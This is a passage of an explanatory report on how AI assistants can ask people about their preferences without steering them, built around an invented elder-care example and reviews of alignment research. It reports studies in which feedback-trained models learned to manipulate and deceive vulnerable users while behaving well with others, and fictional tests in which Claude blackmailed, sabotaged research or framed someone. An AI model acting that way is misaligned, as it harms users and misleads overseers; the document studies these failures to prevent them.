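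| Ask, but give everyone Plan A anyway | 66 | 48 |

Ignoring the answers is no longer safe, because many users would get a plan they no longer want. Following the answers gives users a slightly worse plan, judged by the priorities they started with. Each policy therefore does worse than not asking by at least one of two standards, users' priorities before the question and their priorities after it, even though asking imposed no burden and every answer was sincere.

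An assistant may still have good reason to help Ana refine her values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that pausing to refine one's values is beneficial on average under fairly general conditions. In their method, a person splits a vague option into more precise ones. Plan B is worth 44 points on average, but "assisted living" might cover two kinds of home, one worth 70 points to Ana and one worth 18. The average is still 44, but she can now choose the 70-point home over Plan A, which is worth 66.

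The proof requires that people don't expect the reflection to make an option look better or worse on average. The question about falls fails this requirement. It lowers the average value of Plan A, judged by users' priorities at the time, from 66 to 48, and anyone who knew how the question worked could have predicted the drop. London and Mohseni also exclude experiences that transform what a person cares about, so their result supports helping Ana work out what she already values but doesn't support changing what she values.

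### The incentive to change what people want

An assistant can also gain from changing users' priorities. Suppose its developer scores it on how well the plan fits the priorities the user has at the end. If the assistant learns every user's priorities perfectly and leaves them unchanged, its best average score is 86. If it instead persuades every safety-first user to put independence first and gives everyone Plan A, it scores 90.

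Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model in which the assistant's actions can change how a person evaluates things. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

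The paper compares eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences can change.

| Objective | How it judges the assistant | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each moment | Upsetting people now can pay off if it makes them easier to please later |
| Final reward | By the preferences they end with | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
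| Initial reward | By the preferences they start with | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the assistant must leave preferences to develop as they would without it | Often the assistant can do nothing at all |
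| Myopic reward | By the next moment only | It can reward clickbait, and it makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose that set, and the assistant may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | The result must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only thing that qualifies |

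The example for real-time reward is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

Initial reward doesn't always remove an assistant's incentive to change what the user wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry, changes what he wants, and keeps him there. Something similar could happen to Ana if the assistant kept serving the priorities she stated in the week of her diagnosis.

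ParetoUD is the most cautious objective, and would probably be too cautious for Ana. If she would otherwise stay at home without help, arranging carers is likely to be an improvement under either priority. But selling the house would be worse than doing nothing if she put independence first. As long as Ana could come to have that priority, ParetoUD would rule out the sale, even if she had asked for it every week for a year.

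The examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after it could have influenced them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports experiments in which language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer looking at average behavior could easily overlook the problem, and a frightened user with a new diagnosis might well be one of the vulnerable users.

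In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They propose limiting influence instead, since asking people about their preferences already influences them. One such limit caps how far and how fast an assistant may move a person's preferences relative to a baseline. The question about falls raises the share of users who put safety first from 40% to 70% in one step, so a cap of 10 percentage points would rule it out.

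A cap alone could also block a true and important correction that changed many people's minds. The right baseline may solve this. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, for example. For Ana, the baseline could be a good social worker, who would make the same correction, so making it wouldn't count as extra influence. The proposal is still a sketch. It recommends no limits and includes no experiment showing that anyone could measure preferences well enough to enforce them.

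### Four marks of manipulation

An assistant can influence Ana without manipulating her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that definitions of manipulation rely on, and the difficulties with each.

- *Incentive.* Changing people earns the system a higher score in training. A system may never act on such an incentive, though, and it may also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.
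- *Intent.* The system behaves as if it were planning the effect. One possible sign is that it would change its wording if the wording stopped working. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this.
- *Covertness.* People don't know how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, partly because asking whether an assistant influenced them may prompt them to say yes.
- *Harm.* The person would have been better off without the influence. Judging this means deciding what would have happened otherwise and which changes count as bad.

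If a chain of care homes provided Ana's assistant and trained it on completed moves, the question about falls could have all four marks. If a developer wrote the same question out of concern for her, there might be no incentive or intent behind it, but it would sway just as many people. Steering, as defined at the start, doesn't require incentive or intent, so it is easier to test for than manipulation, because a developer can vary the wording and count the answers.

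The 2023 paper treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. It classes influence that people know about as persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss but commonly count as manipulation. Its list of tactics includes focusing someone's attention on something they fear about an option and heightening that fear. Ana could see that the assistant was talking about falls and still be swayed.

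Telling the truth doesn't rule out manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes.

### Changes that Ana would accept

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system can't separate welcome changes to a person's preferences from unwelcome ones by studying cause and effect alone. It also has to learn the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A system that changed this taste would help that author, but the same change could be an intrusion for someone else.

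People also care about how a change happens. Ana might be glad to feel less attached to her house after visiting a pleasant assisted-living home, but resent feeling that way because a chatbot frightened her. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers. The assistant could say, "I can describe what a serious fall often leads to. Some people find it upsetting, and it may change how you feel about staying at home. Would you like to hear it?"

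This is a good rule for an adviser, but the paper acknowledges that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then get consent for everything else. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than preferences, which makes this harder, but a chronic illness can change them. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that Ana's wishes from before her diagnosis are the real ones. The wording of a question about meta-preferences can also steer the answer, as with any other question.

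### Three tests for a question

These arguments suggest three tests for whether a question is acceptable:

- The answer stays the same when the assistant rewords the question.
- The user still endorses the answer after hearing the opposite framing.
- The question leaves out no relevant option.

To apply the first test, suppose the assistant asks 100 users both of the slanted questions from the start of this section, and the first doesn't affect answers to the second. Thirty users say "independence" both times and 20 say "safety" both times, and all 50 answer in line with their actual priorities. The other 50 give whichever answer the question favors. For them, the assistant still has only its starting estimate of 60 to 40, but it now knows that it shouldn't sell their houses based on one answer.

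The results are less tidy for different kinds of influence.

| What the assistant does | Survives rewording? | Endorsed after the opposite framing? | No relevant option left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a real fall risk | Yes, if the risk itself changed her answer | Yes, if it still matters to her after she hears what she would lose by moving | Only if it also mentions ways to make the house safer |
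| Corrects a false belief | Usually | Usually, if the opposing case is also true | Usually |
| Raises a goal she never considered | Often not at first | Perhaps, after some thought | Yes, and silence might fail |
| Marks one plan "recommended" | No, if her answer follows the label | Perhaps | Yes, if both plans are listed |

In the earlier made-up example, Ana's yearly risk of a serious fall is 20% at home and 8% in assisted living. The assistant should tell her this, because the difference is a reason to move. But if she chooses safety when she hears "20 in 100 fall" and independence when she hears "80 in 100 don't", her choice depends on the wording. The third test is the easiest to fail by accident. If rails and a downstairs bathroom would cut her risk at home to 12%, comparing only 20% with 8% leaves out an option that might suit her better than either plan.

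Suppose Ana falsely believes that residents need permission to go out, and warms to Plan B when she learns that they don't. Her answer has changed a lot, but the assistant hasn't steered her. Even her priority may not have changed, since she may care about independence as much as before and now see that Plan B offers more of it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, deducts 7 points when an assistant ignores a user's factual error and 10 when it repeats the error as fact. Kanwal and Tran also want systems to avoid worsening factual errors that shape preferences, but they don't apply this rule to moral disagreements. An assistant may correct Ana's mistake about the house rules, but not her view that a garden is worth some risk.

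A question can also introduce a goal the user hasn't considered. Ana, for example, may not have thought about how either plan would affect her daughter. If the assistant raises this, she has to form a view on the spot, and her first answer will probably depend on the wording. That dependence is stronger evidence that her view is unsettled than that the question is flawed. Not asking would also affect her decision, because she would be choosing without considering something she might care about. The assistant can ask an open question first, then mention her daughter and return to the subject another day.

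A "recommended" label passes the third test because both plans are on the screen. It fails the first test if Ana's choice changes when the label moves, as patients' choices did when researchers changed the default on a care form. The label rests only on the assistant's 60% guess about her priority. If she follows the label and the assistant records her choice as evidence that it guessed right, the assistant has learned nothing about her.

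The timing of the second test matters. Bob endorses the conspiracy theories once he believes them. Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. So if Ana says in two years that she is happy with the move, that wouldn't show that the question was fair. She should hear the case for the other plan before anyone sells the house.

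Even then, someone has to decide which options are relevant, and every check takes more of her time. None of this is worth the trouble just to settle what time her carers arrive.

### Does neutral wording exist?

One response is that no wording is neutral, because every question has to put something first. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to start with one of them. Some defenders of *nudges*, which are small changes in how people see their choices, conclude that choosing a frame on purpose is not manipulative.

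In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the assistant can't avoid having some effect on Ana, but that doesn't excuse choosing the wording that pushes her hardest.

Steering is also a matter of degree. If the question about falls sways a fraction *f* of the independence-first users, following the answers is worth 86 − 42*f* points. That gives the earlier figure of 65 if half of them are swayed, and about 84 if only one in twenty is. A question that steers slightly can therefore keep most of the benefit of a perfectly neutral one.

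Since some influence will remain, the assistant can tell Ana about the choices it made. It could say, "I started with staying at home because you mentioned your garden. I could have started with safety." This is short, gives her something to object to, and is probably worth saying before a major decision. But it may not undo the effect. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for rewriting a badly slanted question.

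A different view is that influence is acceptable if it works by giving reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two in practice.

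This view explains why the assistant may correct Ana's false belief, and why an unexplained label is suspect. It is less useful for judging reasons that are true but selective, like the list of plane crashes. Applied strictly, it could also rule out too much. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic smoking warnings, which may tell people nothing new but don't seem clearly manipulative. A photograph of a room in an assisted-living home isn't an argument either, but it may help Ana more than a page of reasons. She should also see a photograph of her own kitchen fitted with rails.

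### An adviser that questions the question

Even a balanced question about independence and safety assumes that Ana has to choose between Plan A and Plan B. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) argues that a good adviser should sometimes challenge assumptions like this. Forethought, a research organization, drafted the guidance for AI developers using invented requests for advice, which it also put to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often analyzed the question in detail as posed, even when they could have recognized that they didn't have enough context.

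Under the draft, an assistant may point out that a decision is unusually important and ask whether the person should make it quickly, alone or with only the information they have. It should suggest alternatives when someone presents a choice as having only two options. If it raises something the user didn't ask about, it should say so, for example with "One thing I'll flag separately". It should answer a clear question when it has enough context, and hold back a challenge if it expects the user to find it frustrating or preachy.

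Ana's case supports this. The assistant could ask whether she has to sell the house now or could rent it out for six months while she tries assisted living. If moving turned out to be a mistake, she might then be able to reverse it, which could help her more than any rewording of the original question.

The proposal also has risks. In one invented case, a senior executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power between teams, and Forethought's ideal reply leans towards giving more to the AI safety team. The reply openly includes benefits to society among its reasons, but a user who disagreed might still feel that the adviser had an agenda. The note took a couple of days' work, its conclusions are explicitly tentative, and it reports no test with real users.

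Parts of it would be hard to reconcile with *HumanAgencyBench*, which takes off 3 points when an assistant uses subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer users away from a value they have stated. If Ana says that independence matters most to her and the assistant replies with the risks of living alone, a grader could see either good advice or value manipulation. A sensible compromise is to state the risk once, say why it might matter to her, and then help with the plan she asked for.

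Forethought suggests asking whether the user would be thankful for the challenge, either now or in hindsight. This works as a reminder not to be annoying. But if an assistant were trained to meet this standard, the "in hindsight" part would have the same flaw as final reward, because a user might be very thankful after the assistant had changed their priorities.

The assistant could settle some of this by asking Ana, before it describes either plan, whether she wants it to question the choice itself or only help her decide between the plans. If she only wants help deciding, it should still tell her once, before anything is sold, that renting the house out is possible.

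## Training an assistant to ask useful questions that do not steer

Assistants may ask so few questions partly because of how they are usually trained. Raters mostly judge single replies, and a reply that asks a question probably looks unfinished next to one that answers. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that assistants with more of this training try to ask follow-up questions less often.

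To reward good questions, a developer has to know what the user left out, and real conversations don't record that. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by hiding part of a complete description of what a user wants and rewarding the model for finding out the hidden part.

### Hiding details and rewarding the model for finding them

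The method could apply to many kinds of request, but the researchers tried it on image generation, where people routinely leave out details. The method has four steps.

1. A language model takes a long, human-written description of a photograph and splits it into single details. It gives each detail a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to the image, and writes a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
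2. The system hides between 1 and 15 of the details, picking important ones more often. Another model writes a short request that contains only the rest.
3. The assistant reads the request and questions a simulated user, one question at a time. The simulated user has the full description, but its instructions are to answer only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes its own full description of the image, and a judging model runs the checks for the hidden details on it.

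In one example, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign. An assistant that asks what the sign shows will do better than one that asks about the weather.

The reward is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovers:

Reward = Σ *w* × *c* / Σ *w*, with both sums over the hidden details

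Here *w* is a detail's weight, and *c* is 1 if the assistant's description passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. During training the researchers gave every detail the same weight, so a reward of 0.5 meant the assistant had recovered half the details.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In each round of training it worked on eight requests and attempted each one 32 times, which produced 32 different conversations per request. The researchers then compared each attempt with the others on the same request:

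Advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all 32 attempts

If there were only four attempts and they recovered 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the hidden details, the average would be 50% and the advantages would be +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. Training makes everything the model wrote in the first attempt more likely, including its questions and reasoning, and everything it wrote in the last attempt less likely. Every attempt gets credit for details that are easy to guess from the request alone, and subtracting the group's average removes most of that credit.

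The method rewards whole conversations, so a pointless question in a good conversation also becomes a little more likely. Over thousands of attempts this effect should mostly average out, as long as pointless questions don't tend to appear in the better conversations.

### What the trained model could do

The researchers tested the model on 78 images that it hadn't seen in training.

| Hidden details recovered | Before training | After training |
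|---|---|---|
| Without asking anything | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| With one question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The first row shows that nearly all the model's improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guesses about what pictures usually contain. By contrast, CAPE, the method that predicted preferences from other people's profiles, got most of its score from such guesses.

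A model could also score well by exploiting the simulated user, for example by asking broad questions that bring out several details at once. When the researchers checked 667 answers, 31% contained two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was supposed to give only one. But the assistant hadn't asked about only 1% of the details revealed. Its score therefore came mostly from its questions, though the extra details helped somewhat.

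The trained model was less good at knowing when to stop. The researchers had trained two versions, one with patient simulated users and one with users who could break off at any time. When they let the model decide when to stop, it asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across both versions and both kinds of user. This isn't very surprising, because the model never chose when to stop during training, and the reward didn't penalize questions. A developer could let the model choose during training and subtract a small amount from the reward for each question, much as REVOIR subtracts a penalty for the user's effort.

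Training with impatient users didn't help either, even in tests with impatient users. That version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with people, publishing their analysis plan beforehand. They kept the data of 76 of the 79 participants after slightly relaxing one exclusion rule, which affected three people. Each participant completed six rounds (456 in total). In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They used the original model in three rounds and the trained one in the other three, in random order.

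| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, final image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the photograph. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The similarity scores compare numerical summaries of the texts or images, and 1 would be a perfect match. The gains roughly doubled but are small, and the study didn't measure whether anyone preferred the trained model's images.

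It is still unusually good evidence for this kind of training, since many methods have only been tried on simulated users. But it is weak evidence about priorities, because participants had the photograph in front of them the whole time and could look up the answer to nearly every question. For Ana, the equivalent would be a question like whether her bathroom is upstairs. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often uncertain or still changing when they delegate a task, and that the study's conclusions may not extend to such cases.

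### Earlier ways of rewarding questions

The idea of judging a question by what it leads to is a few years older. In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues had a strong model read a description of an invented person and write an ideal response to that person's request. A smaller model then questioned a simulated version of the person in ten separate conversations. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable, trained the smaller model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks. Training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so they trained it on responses too. *TO-GATE* (2025) extended the approach by also making unsuccessful conversations less likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated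 users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, and trained the model to prefer the clarifying question that led to the right answer for each of them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that work of this kind often aims to resolve a factual query rather than bring out unstated preferences. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded whole simulated conversations for getting the task done, not wasting the user's time and keeping the user engaged. They also tested the resulting model on writing tasks with real people.

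### What these rewards miss

A developer might use the hidden-detail method to train an assistant for people like Ana. Her full profile says that she puts independence first, wants carers after nine, can't stand lilies and likes blue curtains. The system hides all four details. Only her priority, independence, could change the choice between Plan A and Plan B. But if the details are weighted equally, an assistant that learns only her priority gets a reward of 0.25, while one that learns only the other three gets 0.75.

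Better weights would fix this. If the priority had a weight of 0.9 and each taste 0.1, the two rewards would swap. Pranav M R and colleagues found that weighting made almost no difference to their results, but they were recovering the contents of photographs, where a few details rarely outweigh all the others. For a care plan, the developer could set each detail's weight to its value of information.

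Weights don't help with leading questions, because the simulated user answers truthfully from wishes fixed before the conversation, much as in COSHOP. A simulated Ana who puts independence first will say so whether the assistant asks her neutrally or first writes a paragraph about broken hips. Both attempts earn the same reward, so training favors neither wording and won't remove an existing habit of asking leading questions. The habit could grow if leading questions appeared by chance in conversations that went well for other reasons.

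The simulated user also says it has no preference about anything the description doesn't mention. That is sensible for a picture, but a real person with no settled view on independence and safety might well answer anyway, and the question's wording would then matter most. STaR-GATE and the film-profile method of Montazeralghaem and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they also give each simulated person a fixed character.

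The trained image model may have accidentally become less leading in one respect. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more like "What should be included in the background?", which don't suggest an answer. People's answers also contained less hedging, such as "I'm not sure but maybe the left". Less hedging is an improvement when someone is describing a photograph, but if Ana stopped saying "I'm not sure" about her priorities, the assistant might only have lost a useful warning.

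A developer could avoid fixed profiles by rewarding the assistant for how satisfied people are at the end. The people who tested CollabLLM's writing assistant, for instance, rated it from 1 to 10 every few exchanges on how well it understood them and moved the work forward. Such ratings are a reasonable way to evaluate a writing assistant, but using them to train a planning assistant could reward it for steering users.

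Suppose a user puts safety first, and the model makes two attempts at the conversation. In the first, the assistant asks a fair question and gives her Plan B, which she scores at 80. In the second, it talks about her garden until she puts independence first, then gives her Plan A, which she now scores at 90. The average is 85, so the fair conversation has an advantage of −5 and the persuasive one +5. Training would make the persuasive one more likely, even though nobody intended it. This is the incentive to change preferences that Carroll and colleagues described. Because the update compares attempts with each other, even a small difference in satisfaction pushes the model in the same direction each time.

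### Simulated users who react to wording

One possible remedy is to train with simulated users whose answers depend on how the assistant asks. This remedy and the next two are proposals. The table compares the earlier question about falls with its *mirror image*, which is identical except that it steers the other way by dwelling on losing the house.

| Question | Users who say "safety" | Priorities the assistant gets right | Average plan score |
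|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, answered accurately | 40% | 100% | 86 |
| Dwells on losing the house | 20% | 80% | 76 |
| Dwells on falls | 70% | 70% | 65 |
| None, and everyone gets Plan A | – | 60% | 66 |

With these users, slanted questions do lower the reward. As the last two rows show, the reward should depend on the plan rather than on the share of priorities recovered.

It is hard to make simulated users react as people do. A developer would have to run experiments that give real people different wordings at random, then adjust the simulated users until their answers match the real ones. One experiment wouldn't be enough, because the effects of wording in surveys vary a lot, even for the same pair of words. Language models can't simply replace the real people in these experiments either. Pranav M R and colleagues cite recent findings of systematic distortions in simulated people. In their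 own study, for example, impatient simulated users stopped at random, while real participants stopped earlier with the better questioner, perhaps because they felt they had said enough.

Errors in the simulation would carry over to the assistant. If the simulated users were sensitive to "wouldn't you?" but not to vivid descriptions of accidents, the assistant would learn to drop the phrase and keep the descriptions. Giving the simulated users a range of sensitivities would reduce this risk, because no single way of steering would work on all of them.

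Simulated users who can be swayed are also ideal for practicing persuasion. If the developer kept rewarding final satisfaction, training with these users would make the steering worse, because the assistant would get thousands of chances to learn what sways them. So the developer has to settle the reward before training with them.

### Scoring plans against a fairer measure of priorities

The second proposal is to judge each plan by the user's priorities, which the developer measures separately using balanced wording. This is easy for a simulated user, because the developer sets the priority. With volunteers, someone other than the assistant would have to present the case for each side together before the conversation, ask which side they prioritize, and keep the answer from the assistant. The assistant would then score 30 instead of 90 for talking a safety-first volunteer into Plan A.

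The milder of the two slanted questions, the one about losing the house, is still a problem. If the model asked all three questions equally often, the average plan score would be about 75.7. The neutral question would have an advantage of +10.3, the question about losing the house +0.3, and the question about falls −10.7. If the model had asked only the two slanted questions, equally often, the average would be 70.5 and the question about losing the house would have an advantage of +5.5. Training would then reinforce a leading question because it scored better than the only alternative the model had tried.

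Even balanced wording isn't perfectly neutral, and asking volunteers about their priorities before the conversation might lead them to form the priorities that the developer meant to measure. Relying on an early measurement could also penalize honest help. If a volunteer puts independence first, then learns what her condition is likely to involve and changes her mind for good reasons, the assistant would lose points for giving her the plan she now wants. Measuring again a few days later, after she has heard both sides from somebody else, would help distinguish a well-reasoned change from a brief shift caused by the conversation. It would also make training with volunteers slow and expensive, so most developers would probably do it only for a small sample.

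### A penalty for the gap between mirror-image questions

The developer could also penalize slanted wording directly. After the assistant writes a question, a separate model writes its mirror image. Matching groups of simulated users each answer one version, and the difference between their answers reduces the score:

Score = plan score − λ × |share who say "safety" to one version − share who say it to the other|

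λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for a gap of 1. For the questions about falls and the house, the gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If λ is 30, each loses 15 points, which leaves 50 for the question about falls and 61 for the one about losing the house. The neutral question has no lean to reverse, so its score stays at 86. The score for not asking stays at 66, which is now higher than the score for either slanted question.

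At any λ below 20, the question about losing the house would still score higher than not asking. If no neutral question is available, a developer who sets λ above 20 accepts worse plans on average to avoid giving 20 in 100 users the wrong plan because of an answer that the question produced. I think that is the right choice for a house sale, but it is a value judgment that can't be derived from the formula.

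The penalty has several loopholes:

- The gap is zero if both versions leave out the same thing. Neither question about Ana's plans might mention that rails and a downstairs bathroom would make her house safer.
- People give steady answers to unimportant questions. An assistant could keep its penalty low by asking about the carers' hours, so the plan score has to count for enough to make this unattractive.
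- Users who are still forming a preference may react strongly to any change in wording. A high penalty would teach the assistant to avoid the subject with exactly the people who need to discuss it.
- If the assistant wrote its own mirror images, training would favor feeble ones that left the answers unchanged.

The gap also doesn't show what the fair answer would have been. Here the fair answer is 40%, but the midpoint between 70% and 20% is 45%, because the two questions don't push equally hard. Small groups also add noise. With 16 simulated users per version, even a neutral question would show an average gap of about 0.14 by chance and lose about 4 points.

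This training depends on simulated users who react to wording. Users with fixed answers would respond the same way to both versions of a question, so the penalty would be zero however slanted the question was.

### Teaching the reason instead of the phrase

Rewards and penalties cover only the situations in the training data. A model that learns not to say "wouldn't you?" might still describe one plan warmly and the other in one dry sentence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem at Anthropic, with much more serious behavior. Its tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

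| Extra training | Misaligned behavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the roughly 10,000 examples of good behavior in nearly the same situations (second row) hardly helped, while examples that gave the reasons helped a great deal. Training on the advice in the last row achieved the same result as the row above it, with about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. It also produced the best results on a broader assessment, where training on the test-like dilemmas had done less well. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped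 a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely.

A developer could try the same thing with questions. Besides training on conversations in which the assistant asks someone like Ana a fair question, it could also train on ones in which a user wants advice about asking somebody else. For example, a daughter might want her father to move into a care home and wonder how to raise it. A good reply would explain why she should say what she hopes for, ask him what he would miss, and not start by bringing up the neighbor who broke a hip. The model would learn why a question can be unfair from a situation where it isn't the one asking.

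This extrapolates from blackmail, which is easy to recognize and which almost nobody defends, to wording, where people disagree about when a description becomes slanted. If the model writing the training examples can't recognize a subtle slant, its explanations will repeat the mistake. Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they selected examples using the model that scored replies in their usual training. This worked even worse than the simple selection behind the 15% result, apparently because that model was a poor judge of good behavior in these situations.

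Their other successful method was to train on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had trained on first. So the same examples of fair questions might teach one model to avoid certain phrases and another to leave decisions with the user.

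Lindsey (2026) has since written, in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is consistent with this, since it reports a clear failure to generalize as well as some successes. An assistant that has learned to ask fair questions about holidays may therefore not do so about selling a house.

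Teaching principles also can't make up for a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it to do so. If a developer taught an assistant why steering is wrong and then trained it for months on user satisfaction, the later training might well override the teaching.

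The two approaches can support each other if the reward at least doesn't encourage steering. The developer could then leave one subject, such as care in old age, out of the training. If an assistant trained only on jobs, travel and money still asked Ana a fair question about care, it would probably have learned more than a list of phrases to avoid.

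## Testing questions for steering

After training an assistant to ask fair questions, a developer still has to check whether it does. Another language model can review the assistant's conversations in minutes, while a randomized trial with people takes weeks and costs far more. But only the trial measures how the questions affect real users, so the model's review is mainly useful for finding problems early.

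### Judging the wording

Two recent projects on automated research interviews used a language model to judge whether questions were leading. Both count a question as leading if it takes something for granted. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) also counts questions that introduce new content or pass judgment on the person's answer. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also counts those that suggest an expected answer or otherwise push the person towards one response. The two definitions agree on obvious cases but would probably classify some of the planning assistant's other questions differently.

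| What the assistant asks Ana | Anugraha and colleagues | Ivey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "You'd want to stay in your own home, wouldn't you?" | Leading | Leading |
| "Does it matter to you how each plan would affect your daughter?" (Ana hasn't mentioned her) | Leading, because it introduces new content | Not leading |
| "That's very sensible. What else matters to you?" | Leading, because it judges her answer | Not leading |
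| "Which matters more to you, independence or safety?" (without mentioning that rails would make her house safer) | Not leading | Not leading |

The stricter definition suits research interviews, where the researcher wants to hear what people bring up themselves. A planning assistant sometimes has to raise a goal the user hasn't considered, so the second definition suits it better.

Anugraha and colleagues' judge scored the questions from 70 interviews about AI at work. Their own system, SparkMe, conducted half of the interviews, and a rival, MimiTalk, conducted the rest. On a scale from 1 (strongly leading) to 3 (clean), SparkMe's questions averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk's 2.973, so the judge found at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's leading to any degree. Only five questions got the lowest score. One of them began by telling a data scientist how great it was that they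 had had positive experiences with AI, then asked, in balanced-sounding terms, whether AI had made their skills more valuable or less necessary.

These rates may be too low. The researchers don't report how often this judge agrees with people, and five experts who read 20 of the transcripts noticed that SparkMe sometimes asked long, heavily framed questions. The judge also gives its lowest score only if the person's reply raises doubts about whether the answer is their own, so a leading question that produces a natural reply might not get that score.

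Ivey and colleagues did compare their judge with three human experts, who labeled 100 interview excerpts. The experts' agreement with one another on leading questions was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their median label was 0.70, so it was about as reliable as another expert. The researchers also ran five AI interviewers on three topics, with 450 real participants and with simulated ones. The numbers of leading questions in the real and simulated interviews correlated at 0.98. The correlation was still 0.93 when a tiny model played the participants, probably because the wording of the questions depends mostly on the interviewer. A developer can therefore compare how often assistants ask leading questions without recruiting participants, but the count doesn't show whether the questions changed people's answers.

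Even a good judge raises many false alarms when leading questions are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions are leading, and the judge catches 80% of them but flags 3% of the fair ones. It would flag 32 leading questions and about 29 fair ones, so someone would have to check the flagged questions by hand.

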